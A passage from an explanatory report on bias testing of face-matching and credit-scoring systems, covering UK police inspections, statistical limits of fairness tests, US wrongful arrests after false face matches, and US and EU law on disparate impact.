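The published figures cannot settle this argument because they include every search that returned a possible match, whether or not the culprit was among the results. Of every 1,000 searches, 560 returned a possible match at the old threshold and 140 at the new one. If 200 of the 420 lost results had included the culprit, police lost many useful leads, but if only 20 had, they lost few and spared hundreds of innocent people from scrutiny. The Home Office could estimate how many had included the culprit by rerunning old searches from cases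 where other evidence later established who committed the crime.

Police leaders relied on human checks to make up for the bias. After the test, they reissued training and guidance to people who use the database. The Home Office said trained officers review every result before taking action. As of November 2025, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, although false face matches have led to wrongful arrests in the United States. Nobody had counted how many people British police had questioned because of a false match.

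Few people outside the police and the Home Office knew about the problem. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned of it only in late November 2025. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). On the day the laboratory's report was published, the APCC (2025), which represents elected police and crime commissioners, also expressed concern about the built-in bias.

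For more than a year, the people who knew about the bias were mainly those who would have to give up leads to reduce it. The lenders in the previous section face a similar conflict when an executive decides whether a fairer model is worth its cost, but they expect a regulator to examine their records, whereas the police faced no such examination.

### The replacement and the 2026 inspection

In December 2025, the Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm that independent testing had found to have "no statistically significant bias". It planned further tests in early 2026 and expected the software to be in use that year. The result is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on the size of the test and the match threshold used. Cognitec's software would also have had no statistically significant gap in false positives if the National Physical Laboratory had tested it only at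 thresholds of 0.85 or above.

The Home Office also asked HMICFRS, the inspectorate of police forces in England and Wales, to examine how police use these searches. The *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* announced the inspection and expressed confidence that training and established procedures protected the public from the bias.

The inspectors reported in November 2026, and their findings do not justify that confidence. According to Bot Mutiny, some investigators did not know that a possible match is intelligence rather than evidence and that they needed to make further enquiries before acting on it. Others knew but did not always check enough. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the software's results that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors warned that police could arrest the wrong people.

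Inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Either the old software was still in use during the inspection or its replacement had not solved the problem.

Some faults made false matches more likely or harder to discover. Officers submitted blurred images and pictures containing several faces. Forces kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so the people in them could still appear as candidates. CaraComp adds that police did not always record their searches. A false match could therefore make someone a suspect, and a later reviewer would have no record that could reveal the mistake.

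UK police made 291,341 searches of this kind in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. That figure may include systems other than the national database, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier 56% and 14%, but it is much closer to the rate at the lower threshold. It does not measure how many of the roughly 216,000 searches with a possible match returned the right person.

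In 2025 the inspectorate had itself urged forces to take full advantage of retrospective searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. It is consistent to want police to use a helpful tool both more often and more carefully, but more searches expose more people to false matches.

The ICO's audits found similar weaknesses. In August 2026 the ICO reported that forces complied less well with data protection rules when they searched stored images than when they used live cameras (Infosecurity Magazine, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*). It told forces to keep clear records and to check that their systems were accurate and that they had taken steps against bias. Its overall verdict was that compliance "remains inconsistent" (quoted in Local Government Lawyer, *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*).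 In November 2026 the government announced legislation and a new watchdog (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

### Live cameras and the Essex threshold

Live face matching compares passers-by with a watchlist of people the police want to find. Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it in March 2026, according to POST. Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime in London, told Wilding and Boffey that officers detained him for 30 minutes after live face matching misidentified him, until he could prove his identity. He is suing the Metropolitan Police.

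Error rates for live cameras can look tiny because the cameras scan so many people. Police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces in a five-month trial and reported nine incorrect alerts and 122 arrests, according to Bot Mutiny. That is about one incorrect alert for every 150,000 scans. But hardly anyone who walks past a camera is on the watchlist, so an officer deciding whether to stop someone needs to know what share of alerts are wrong. If each of the 122 arrests came from one correct alert and there were no other alerts, that share would be 9 in 131, or about 7%. Neither figure shows whether the nine people came disproportionately from one group.

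Essex Police used face-matching software from Corsight but took its threshold from a test of NEC's software, which the Metropolitan Police uses. The force said in its equality assessment that it would use a threshold of at least 0.6, because false positives were equal across groups at that level. The National Physical Laboratory had found this when it tested the NEC software.

Each face-matching product scores similarity on its own scale, so the National Physical Laboratory warns that thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable. In its test of the national database, for example, Cognitec's software returned innocent people in a third of searches at a threshold of 0.70, and would have returned even more at 0.60. That test used a much larger collection than a typical watchlist, which accounts for part of the difference. Essex therefore could not tell from the NEC result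 how often its own cameras would pick out the wrong person, or whether they would do so equally often in each group.

Essex later paused its live cameras after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The force did this before the ICO audited it. In March 2026, the ICO was still working with Essex to make sure it dealt with those risks.

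## What can a bias test fail to detect?

Essex Police took its face-match threshold from a test of another company's software, a mistake that anyone could have caught by comparing the product names. Other failures are harder to spot, because a maker can test the right system and do the arithmetic correctly but still miss a disparity that harms people.

### Wrong labels

Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 people, and 100 people in each group commit the same offence. Police arrest 60 of the offenders in group A, which they patrol more heavily, and 30 in group B. A model trained on arrests predicts them perfectly, so it flags the same 60 people in group A and 30 in group B.

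| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 60 | 30 |
| People flagged but not arrested | 0 | 0 |
| Share of arrested people flagged | 100% | 100% |
| Share of offenders flagged | 60% | 30% |

If the tester checks the model's predictions against arrests, the model makes no errors in either group, even though it flags offenders in group A twice as often as offenders in group B who did the same thing. The tester can see that the model flags 6% of one group and 3% of the other, but the arrest records seem to justify this gap. Testing more people would not help, because the extra records would have the same omissions.

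An anonymous survey could reveal the problem by asking people whether they have committed the offence. If about 10% of each group say yes, the police can conclude that they catch about 60% of offenders in one group and 30% in the other. A survey of 1,000 people in each group would estimate the rates to within about two percentage points. Lum and Isaac similarly used a health survey to compare drug use in Oakland with police records. For burglary and assault, researchers can survey victims instead. The US government's National Crime Victimization Survey covers crimes that people never reported to the police.

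Burglary victims seldom know who broke in, so their survey answers are more useful for checking where a tool sends patrols than whom it scores as dangerous. People also conceal offences from interviewers, and if one group trusts interviewers less, the survey will understate that group's offending. An anonymous survey cannot show which 70 offenders in group B the police missed, so it can reveal the bias but cannot supply correct labels for retraining.

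Lenders can have the same problem. Suppose 100 of 1,000 borrowers in each group fall three months behind, but branch staff reschedule some of the loans before the system records a default. If they do this for 40 borrowers in the first group and 70 in the second, the records show 60 defaults in the first and 30 in the second. A lender can correct this more easily than a police force can, because it probably still has the original payment dates on file, but it has no such records for the applicants it refused.

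### Too few people

A test can also miss a disparity because it includes too few people. The number needed in each group to distinguish two error rates, p₁ and p₂, is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. To distinguish error rates of 1% and 2%, a tester needs about 2,300 people in each group. The system must be able to make the mistake in question about each of them, so a lender checking for wrongful refusals has to count only reliable payers.

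The rarer the errors, the larger the sample a bias test needs to compare groups. About 200 people per group are enough to distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 20%, but distinguishing 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500 per group. As a system becomes more accurate, it therefore becomes harder to detect that one group's error rate is twice another's.

Groups that combine traits, such as Black women, are even smaller. If 13% of a test sample of 10,000 people are Black, about 650 will be Black women, and perhaps 130 of those will be under 30. Comparing 650 Black women with 650 white men would detect a difference between error rates of 2% and 1% only about a third of the time. The British test of the national police database included 60 Black women. Even if a test of that size finds no errors, the true error rate could be almost 5%.

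Testing for bias by race and by sex separately can miss bias against a group defined by both, such as Black women. Suppose a system wrongly flags 2% of Black men, 6% of Black women, 6% of white men and 2% of white women, with equal numbers of people in each group. The error rate is then 4% for Black people, white people, men and women. The system passes both tests, even though it wrongly flags Black women three times as often as Black men.

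Checking many combinations can also turn up gaps that are due to chance. Five racial groups, two sexes and four age bands make 40 combinations. If a tester compares each with a reference group at the 5% level, about two will show a statistically significant gap even if the system treats everyone equally. With a standard correction for this, the tester needs about 4,900 cases per group, instead of about 2,300, to distinguish a rate of 1% from a rate of 2%.

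The most direct remedy is to recruit more people from small groups than their share of the population. That works for face matching, where a laboratory can pay volunteers. A lender with 200 customers from some group cannot recruit more just for a test, but it could combine several years of records or pool results with other lenders that use the same model.

Testers can also change what counts as a pass. American courts have long required people who allege discrimination to show that a disparity is not due to chance. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) argues that firms should face similar scrutiny when they claim that their systems are fair. Suppose a lender tolerates a gap of three percentage points and measures a gap of one point, give or take four. The gap is not statistically significant, so the lender passes the usual test. If the lender had to show instead that the gap was below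 three points, it would fail, because the true gap could be as large as five. This rule gives lenders a reason to collect more data, though a small lender might never collect enough to pass.

### Choosing a test that the system will pass

Makers usually decide how to test their own systems, so they can pick a favourable test, even by accident. Black, Gillis and Hall trained four types of model on mortgage data from Boston, using a method meant to reduce the gap between men's and women's approval rates. They randomly divided the records into training and test sets ten times. Logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, had an average gap of 20 percentage points, about twice that of any other type. But on one of the ten divisions, its gap was 6.7 points, the smallest of the four.

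A developer who happened to use that division would conclude that the least fair type of model was the fairest. A dishonest developer could try all ten divisions and report only that one. The same reversal was possible with a German credit dataset, where logistic regression had the largest average gap, at 9.2 points, but a gap of only 0.8 points on its best division. Black, Gillis and Hall call this selective reporting "d-hacking", after p-hacking, in which researchers vary an analysis until they get a statistically significant result.

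*Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes two other ways to get a favourable result. A maker can leave out a group for which the system does badly, or try several fairness measures and report the one that looks best. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) showed that a single model's fairness score could vary widely depending on how they evaluated it. A maker could also test a face-matching system at a threshold that no police force uses.

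*Fairness Hacking* calls Northpointe's defence of COMPAS arguably the most famous case of this practice. The example is debatable, because unequal base rates meant COMPAS was bound to fail some test. Choosing one measure is reasonable if the maker can defend the choice. It becomes misleading when the maker chooses after seeing the results, or presents a pass on one measure as proof that the system is fair in general.

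Systems that produce text give makers even more choice, because an answer in words is harder to score than an approval or a refusal. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, used four case studies to show how such a system can pass a test and still discriminate in use:

- A model can perform equally well for each group on a standard measure but still lead an employer to select fewer Black and Hispanic candidates. Similarly, a lender might find that a model's summaries of loan applications are equally accurate for every group, yet some might put missed payments first and make the underwriter more likely to refuse.
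- In red teaming, testers try to provoke harmful answers. The results vary so much with the method of attack that an unfair model may pass.
- A model that treats groups alike when it answers a single question may not do so in a longer conversation.
- Users can change settings, such as how random the answers are, and this can change how fairly the model behaves.

Because of the last two problems, a lender may use a model in ways its maker never tested. Zollo and colleagues think regulators cannot fix this just by writing more detailed rules, because researchers first need reliable methods for testing these systems.

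Better methods already exist for conventional models. Black, Gillis and Hall recommend repeating the test on several splits of the data and reporting confidence intervals, as developers already do for accuracy. They also suggest that developers register their test plan in advance and record every analysis they run. A regulator could also test models on data the developers have never seen, but it would have to keep updating that data because developers could learn to pass the test by taking it repeatedly. These steps don't guarantee that developers will choose a sensible measure, but they make it easier to detect when developers have chosen a convenient one.

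### Changes after release

A fair test result may not last if the people the system assesses change. Suppose a lender approves anyone who earns at least $40,000. In the year of the test, 75% of applicants in group A and 60% in group B earn that much, so the adverse impact ratio is 0.80. Then a recession hits an industry that employs many people in group B, and the shares fall to 72% and 45%. The ratio drops to 0.63, although the lender has not changed its rule.

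Moving a model to a new place can have the same effect. In another experiment, Black, Gillis and Hall trained and tested mortgage models on records from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, then applied them to a more rural area nearby. The gaps below are percentage-point differences in approval rates between men and women.

| Type of model | Gap in Suffolk | Gap in rural area | Accuracy in Suffolk | Accuracy in rural area |
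|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.8 | 12.1 | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| Logistic regression | 8.7 | 30.6 | 81.9% | 91.8% |
| Random forest | 1.0 | 5.9 | 91.3% | 94.7% |
| Support vector machine | 1.1 | 2.7 | 91.3% | 92.9% |

The gap grew for every model, and the one that looked fairest in Suffolk was not the fairest in the rural area. Accuracy also rose for every model, so a lender that monitored only accuracy would have thought its model had improved, even if the gap had more than tripled. The gaps also grew for all four types of model when the researchers trained them to predict incomes in California and applied them in Tennessee.

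These are small demonstrations, but they fit with larger studies that Black, Gillis and Hall review. Ding and colleagues used census data to train models in one state and test them in another, and found that the models could become more or less fair. Giguere and colleagues found that when the population changed, common methods for making models fair mostly failed to preserve the original result, including some methods designed for such changes. A system can also cause the change itself, as in the feedback loops described earlier.

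The obvious remedy is to repeat the test regularly and before using the system somewhere new. Lenders can compare approval rates every month, but they must wait longer to compare error rates because borrowers can take a year or more to default. Researchers have also developed training methods that aim to keep a model fair across many populations. Some need data from the new population, some need a full account of cause and effect in the data, and others make the model much less accurate to protect against changes that may never happen.

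### Wrongful arrests after face matches

A bias test of face-matching software measures how often the software suggests the wrong person, but not what detectives do with the suggestion. In the United States, detectives have repeatedly arrested people the software suggested when other evidence could have ruled them out.

One of them was Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber in Fort Myers, Florida. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, represents him in a lawsuit. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026).

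In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. An officer used a phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched for the face and reported a "93% match on facial features" to Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. A restaurant manager then picked Dillon out of a photo line-up. Police arrested him in August 2024 and held him overnight. Prosecutors later dropped the case, but Dillon told Good Morning America that it took nearly a year to clear the arrest from his record.

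A 93% match score does not mean a 93% chance that two pictures show the same person. Florida's statewide face-matching system held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If only one stranger in a million reached the same score, a search of it would return about 38 strangers. Even if the list also included the culprit, a candidate picked from it at random would have only a 1 in 39 chance of being that person.

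The line-up mostly repeated the software's error, though it seemed to confirm the match. The software had picked Dillon because he looked like the man in the footage. Police then chose the other faces in the line-up for their resemblance to Dillon, not to the culprit, so Dillon was likely to look most like the man the manager remembered. According to the complaint, a witness picked the falsely matched person from a line-up in more than half of the 15 known US cases.

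The complaint alleges that the investigating officer left several facts out of the warrant application:

- Licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county during the three days around the incident.
- The manager had described the suspect as a regular customer, and Dillon lived in Fort Myers.
- Dillon had told the officer by phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose.
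- The manager had not seen everything that happened between the suspect and the girl.
- The picture was poor, and the department's own policy treated face matches only as leads.

The officer also never asked McDonald's for older footage or for records of the suspect's order, which he had apparently placed online.

Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, describe similar failures elsewhere.

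| Person arrested | Police investigation and year of arrest | What police overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey, 2019 | They did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that pointed to someone else |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit, 2019 | His arms were covered in tattoos, unlike the suspect's |
| Kimberlee Williams | Maryland, 2021 | She lived in Oklahoma and was there at the time of the crimes |
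| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, 2023 | She was eight months pregnant, unlike the suspect |
| Trevis Williams | New York City, 2025 | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |

Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail. A bank investigator had sent a picture of the suspect to an email list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran the search. The bank did not tell Montgomery County police who had run it or how, and it told two other counties only that someone had "recognized" Williams. Police in the three counties could not have checked for bias in software they could not identify.

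The ACLU's count of 15 omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, so there are at least 16 known cases. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gave a lower count of at least nine as of March 2026. The true number may be much higher, because a *Washington Post* investigation, summarised by the AI Incident Database, found cases in which police had not told defendants about the software. Nobody can calculate how often searches lead to wrongful arrests without knowing how many searches US police carry out.

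Several of the people arrested took legal action in 2026 or saw their cases advance:

- Dillon sued in June. The same month, reports emerged that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had arrested Jalil Richardson, a North Carolina resident, after another false match. Richardson told Action News Jax that he spent more than 50 days in jail, while the ACLU's complaint puts it at nearly three months.
- In September, Angela Lipps sued the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. US Marshals had arrested her at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four children (TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026)). She alleges that police sought no corroborating evidence, as McConvey (2026) reports in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months*.
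- Also in September, the ACLU and the Innocence Project joined Jason Killinger's lawsuit over his arrest in Reno, Nevada, which followed a match by a casino's system (Burt, 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*).
- In November, a federal judge allowed Osorio's lawsuit to proceed and ruled that an uncorroborated AI match cannot justify an arrest, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The detective denies wrongdoing.

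Police leaders can reasonably reply that the software worked as intended by finding a lookalike, and that these detectives failed to check a result meant only as a lead. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, has said that he would probably throw an officer out of his office for offering a face match as probable cause, News From The States reports. But Jacksonville Beach and Florence both had policies that treated matches only as leads. According to the complaint, the Jacksonville Beach policy did not specify what further evidence an officer needed before seeking a warrant.

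Yu and Wessler report that most of the people in the known cases are Black. The software may produce more false matches for Black people, but police may also search for Black suspects more often, hold more photographs of Black people, or check matches to Black people less carefully. A test of the software measures only the first of these possible causes. It might also have missed the risk to Dillon, because the man in the footage was white, and tests generally find fewer false matches for white men.

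A police force could learn more by testing its officers and face recognition software together. It could give officers searches with known answers, including some in which the culprit is not in the photo collection, then measure how often they accept an innocent candidate from each group. Professional face examiners made errors about 30% of the time in simulations of this kind, according to the ACLU's complaint. Such a test would not show whether officers check alibis, so the force would also need to review what independent evidence officers had before each arrest in real cases.

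### Unequal use of risk scores

People can also respond differently to the same risk score depending on whom it describes. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked people recruited online to predict the risk posed by criminal defendants, and showed some of them a computer's risk assessment. The assessments led participants to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. Participants who saw the assessment were also less accurate than the assessment alone.

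*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports an experiment with 2,140 people on pretrial detention and government loans. In the loan setting, seeing a risk assessment made participants more cautious, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. In the detention setting, it made them more sensitive to risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. The participants were not judges or loan officers, so professionals might respond differently.

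*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) studied judges in Kentucky, where a 2011 law made release without money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Judges overrode this default more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Some of the difference could reflect information that judges had but the records did not, such as details of the alleged crime.

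A bias test of the scores alone would not show whether judges treat Black and white defendants with the same score differently. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants have the same moderate score, and 20% of each group would miss court or be arrested again if released, so the score is equally accurate for both. If judges release 70% of the Black defendants and 80% of the white defendants, the ten-point gap appears only in the judges' decisions.

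Lenders can have the same problem when loan officers overrule a model. If officers approve 15% of the white applicants the model refuses but only 5% of the Black applicants it refuses, a test of the model's own decisions will miss the difference. The lender can find it by recording every override and comparing the rates for applicants with similar files. Courts could do the same with judges' decisions.

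### Which failures could better testing repair?

Makers could fix many of these problems by testing more people, committing to a method in advance and repeating the test after release. The main obstacles are cost and makers' reluctance to look for unfavorable results. Testing the final decisions as well as the software can also measure unequal overrides.

Wrong labels are harder to deal with because the tester needs evidence from outside the system's own records. Payment dates or victim surveys sometimes provide it. But if an offence has no victim to report it and offenders will not admit to it, there may be no reliable way to find out whether police detect it equally in each group.

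Better bias testing also cannot detect a harm that falls equally on every group. Suppose that when a suspect is not in the photo collection, face-matching software returns an innocent person in 10% of searches, whatever the suspect's race, sex or age. The software would pass a bias test, but 10,000 such searches would give police about 1,000 innocent people to investigate. An ordinary accuracy test would reveal that risk. Neither test can ensure that a detective reads other evidence already in the file, such as a licence plate report.

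## What does the law require when a test finds a disparity?

Suppose a lender tests its model and finds that it approves Black applicants at 72% of the rate for white applicants. The lender's legal duties then depend on the type of loan and where the applicants live. Since July 2026, the US federal credit regulator has treated such a result for credit cards as a possible violation only if someone intended it. For mortgages, or for any loan in New Jersey, the lender may still have to justify its model. Starting in December 2027, the EU will require makers of credit models to look for bias and reduce it. British police must try to find out whether their face-matching software is biased, but no law sets a limit on how large a disparity can be.

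### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

Regulation B contains the detailed rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. From 1977 to 2026 it included an "effects test", its name for disparate impact. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the rule that removed the test, describes the old standard. A claim had three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group disproportionately.
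2. The lender shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need.
3. The claimant can still win by showing that the lender could reasonably meet that need as well in a less harmful way.

The framework comes from employment law, in which the claimant has to prove the first and third steps and the employer the second.

In the earlier example of two equally accurate models, the first approved group B less often than group A, while the second approved both equally often. If the lender used the first model, a refused applicant from group B could point to the gap. The lender would reply that its model predicts default, and the applicant could then point to the second model.

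These steps don't require a lender to run a bias test. They gave lenders a reason to test, because someone else might find the disparity and the better model first. Regulators' examinations added to the pressure. But a lender that tested, found the better model and ignored it would have created evidence against itself.

Congress tried to reduce this risk in 1996 by making some self-tests confidential if the lender corrects any likely violation it finds. Regulation B limits the protection to tests that create new information, such as sending pairs of pretend applicants to a branch. The protection does not cover statistical analysis of existing loan files, which includes most of the model testing described earlier.

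### How federal regulators abandoned the claim

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) argues that this liability violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal treatment because it requires race-oriented policies to rebalance outcomes. The order told agencies to give enforcement a low priority, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*. The order also told the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact.

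An executive order can change what agencies do, even though it cannot repeal a statute. Hinshaw's *The CFPB’s Proposed Disparate Impact Amendments to Regulation B* reports that the CFPB closed the parts of its examinations and investigations that relied on disparate impact and terminated existing orders based on it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred upcoming fair lending examinations (Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*).

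The CFPB proposed changing Regulation B in November 2025 and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It adopted the rule without substantial changes, effective 21 July 2026. Regulation B now states that the effects test does not apply under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A neutral criterion violates the rule only if it serves as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to help or harm people on that basis.

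A lender still breaks the law if it uses ZIP codes to exclude Black applicants. The CFPB considers it legal to use them because they predict default, even if a test shows that they exclude many Black applicants who would have repaid. A lender that keeps the model after seeing that result knows about the harm but does not necessarily intend it. Industry groups asked the CFPB to confirm that statistical disparities alone cannot prove intentional discrimination, but the agency left that question to the courts.

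Lenders also asked the CFPB to confirm that they may keep using proxy methods, such as estimating race from surnames and addresses, to check their compliance. The CFPB declined, saying the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation, but the rule does not ban these tests. The CFPB's constitutional argument against decisions made in response to racial outcomes may make lenders more nervous, because choosing a model for its smaller racial gap could count as such a decision.

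On 7 August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which oversees many nonbank lenders, also ended its disparate-impact enforcement (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The FTC argued that cases without discriminatory intent exceed its authority and effectively make companies decide by race (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). It will also no longer bring "unfair discrimination" claims, which treat discrimination as an unfair business practice (Auto Remarketing, 2026, *Additional insight into FTC’s move involving disparate impact from Hudson Cook*).

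### The legal argument over the credit statute

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact. In 2015, it held that the Fair Housing Act does, partly because that law forbids practices that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The Court said a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actor's state of mind, and when that reading fits the law's purpose.

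The CFPB relies on the lack of wording about effects in the credit statute. The statute forbids a lender to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The old effects test rested entirely on congressional committee reports. One Senate report from 1976 said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and cited a leading employment case on disparate impact as a guide. The CFPB argues that Congress votes on statutes, not on committee reports.

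Opponents argue that "on the basis of" does refer to effects, because the Supreme Court used the phrase in that same employment case in 1971, three years before Congress passed the credit statute. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that is helping to sue the CFPB, makes this argument in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* and adds that Congress amended the statute several times without removing disparate impact. Other opponents point out that courts setting punitive damages must consider how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answers that intentional conduct ranges from recklessness to deliberate harm.

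The 2015 decision also contains the most difficult precedent for the CFPB. The Court held that disparate impact applies to a second section of the Fair Housing Act, on property transactions such as mortgages, although that section, like the credit statute, forbids discrimination without mentioning effects. The CFPB argues that the housing section differs because it exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, sex and other protected traits, and this exemption would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination. The credit statute's exemptions, it says, permit practices such as asking about marital status, which could otherwise be disparate treatment.

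Two federal appeals courts have held that the credit statute covers disparate impact, though the Supreme Court later set aside one of those decisions for other reasons. Two more have assumed that it does without deciding the question, and none of the four analysed the text closely. Under a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, so they need not accept the CFPB's new reading or its old one.

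The two sides also disagree about the Constitution. The CFPB is concerned that lenders will balance results by race to avoid liability, although it does not call disparate-impact liability unconstitutional. Opponents reply that the Supreme Court has accepted such claims in employment and housing, and that lenders are not filling a fixed number of places, so approving one applicant need not disadvantage another. That is often true, but in the example of the two models, switching to the one without a gap meant refusing more of group A's reliable payers.

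Opponents have filed two lawsuits. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, DC, in May 2026. Its lawyers include Relman Colfax, the firm that monitored Upstart. According to NCLC, the plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts the statute. They also challenge how the CFPB made it, citing a 32-day comment period, an inadequate analysis of costs and benefits, and an acting director who allegedly lacked the authority to issue it. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues.

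The National Urban League (a civil rights group) and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit in Boston's federal court on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). The plaintiffs challenge the end of the effects test and two other changes, which narrow the ban on discouraging applicants and restrict lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the case as widening the existing legal battle.

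### What still binds American lenders

Borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims under the credit statute, but they now have to persuade a judge that the CFPB has misread it. Mortgage applicants can more safely rely on the Fair Housing Act, which also covers refinancing and home equity loans. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but it cannot overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision that the Act allows these claims.

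Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), which defends the CFPB's rule, therefore expects it to matter most for credit cards, car finance, personal loans and some small business loans. It warns lenders operating in several states that much of the legal risk has moved to state law.

Massachusetts has treated a lender's lack of testing as a failing, in addition to challenging its results. In July 2025 it announced a settlement with Earnest, a student loan company (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025)). The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the legal document, alleges that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $2.5 million.

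A test might have caught the problems the state alleged. Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans scored applicants partly on the average default rate at their college. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Underwriters could also override the model without recording why, and in internal messages they discussed their own biases. Earnest designed a later model at least partly to replicate the earlier lending decisions, so arbitrary human choices could have carried over into it.

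The company's policy required staff to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met fair lending rules, but the officer never received a certificate.

The settlement requires Earnest to test its models every year and after certain events, such as an update or a credible complaint from an employee. Earnest must also retrain or otherwise modify its models as needed to comply with discrimination law, though the settlement sets no maximum disparity. The settlement binds only Earnest, and no court ruled on the allegations. But the state based part of its case on its own ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, which the CFPB's rule does not change.

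Other states have taken different approaches:

- **New Jersey** has adopted regulations stating that disparate impact applies to lending. A lender there may have to justify a disparity and consider alternatives, but a duty to justify results is not a duty to test for them.
- **California**'s legislature has passed a bill that would let the state step up enforcement of discrimination laws in lending and housing, as Place (2026), in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*, reported in September. More enforcement would give lenders a stronger reason to test.
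- **Colorado** passed a law in 2024 that would have required users of high-risk systems, including credit models, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to carry out impact assessments. The legislature postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law due to take effect in January 2027. The new law relies on notices, explanations and human review, and drops the duty of care and the assessments.

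Federal law puts less pressure on American police than on lenders. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that the main statute against race discrimination by recipients of federal money, which include many police forces, does not authorise disparate-impact claims. Unless someone can show intent, the statute does not require police to test for bias or respond to the results.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU regulates AI systems partly as products, so its AI Act comes closer than American law to treating bias testing as a quality check. The Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. It does the same for several police uses, including most face matching and some tools that assess a person's risk of offending.

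Makers of high-risk systems must examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, then take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Before release, they must test the system against metrics and thresholds they set in advance. If a system keeps learning after release, they must reduce the risk of feedback loops. A maker that has reason to think its system breaks these rules must correct, withdraw or disable it.

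The Act therefore requires makers to test for bias and act on what they find, but it lets them choose the fairness measure and the acceptable gap, within limits set by technical standards and regulators. A maker could test approval rates, error rates or something else, and the same system can pass one test and fail another, as happened with COMPAS. Lenders must also assess how a high-risk credit model is likely to affect people's rights before they start using it, whether or not they built it.

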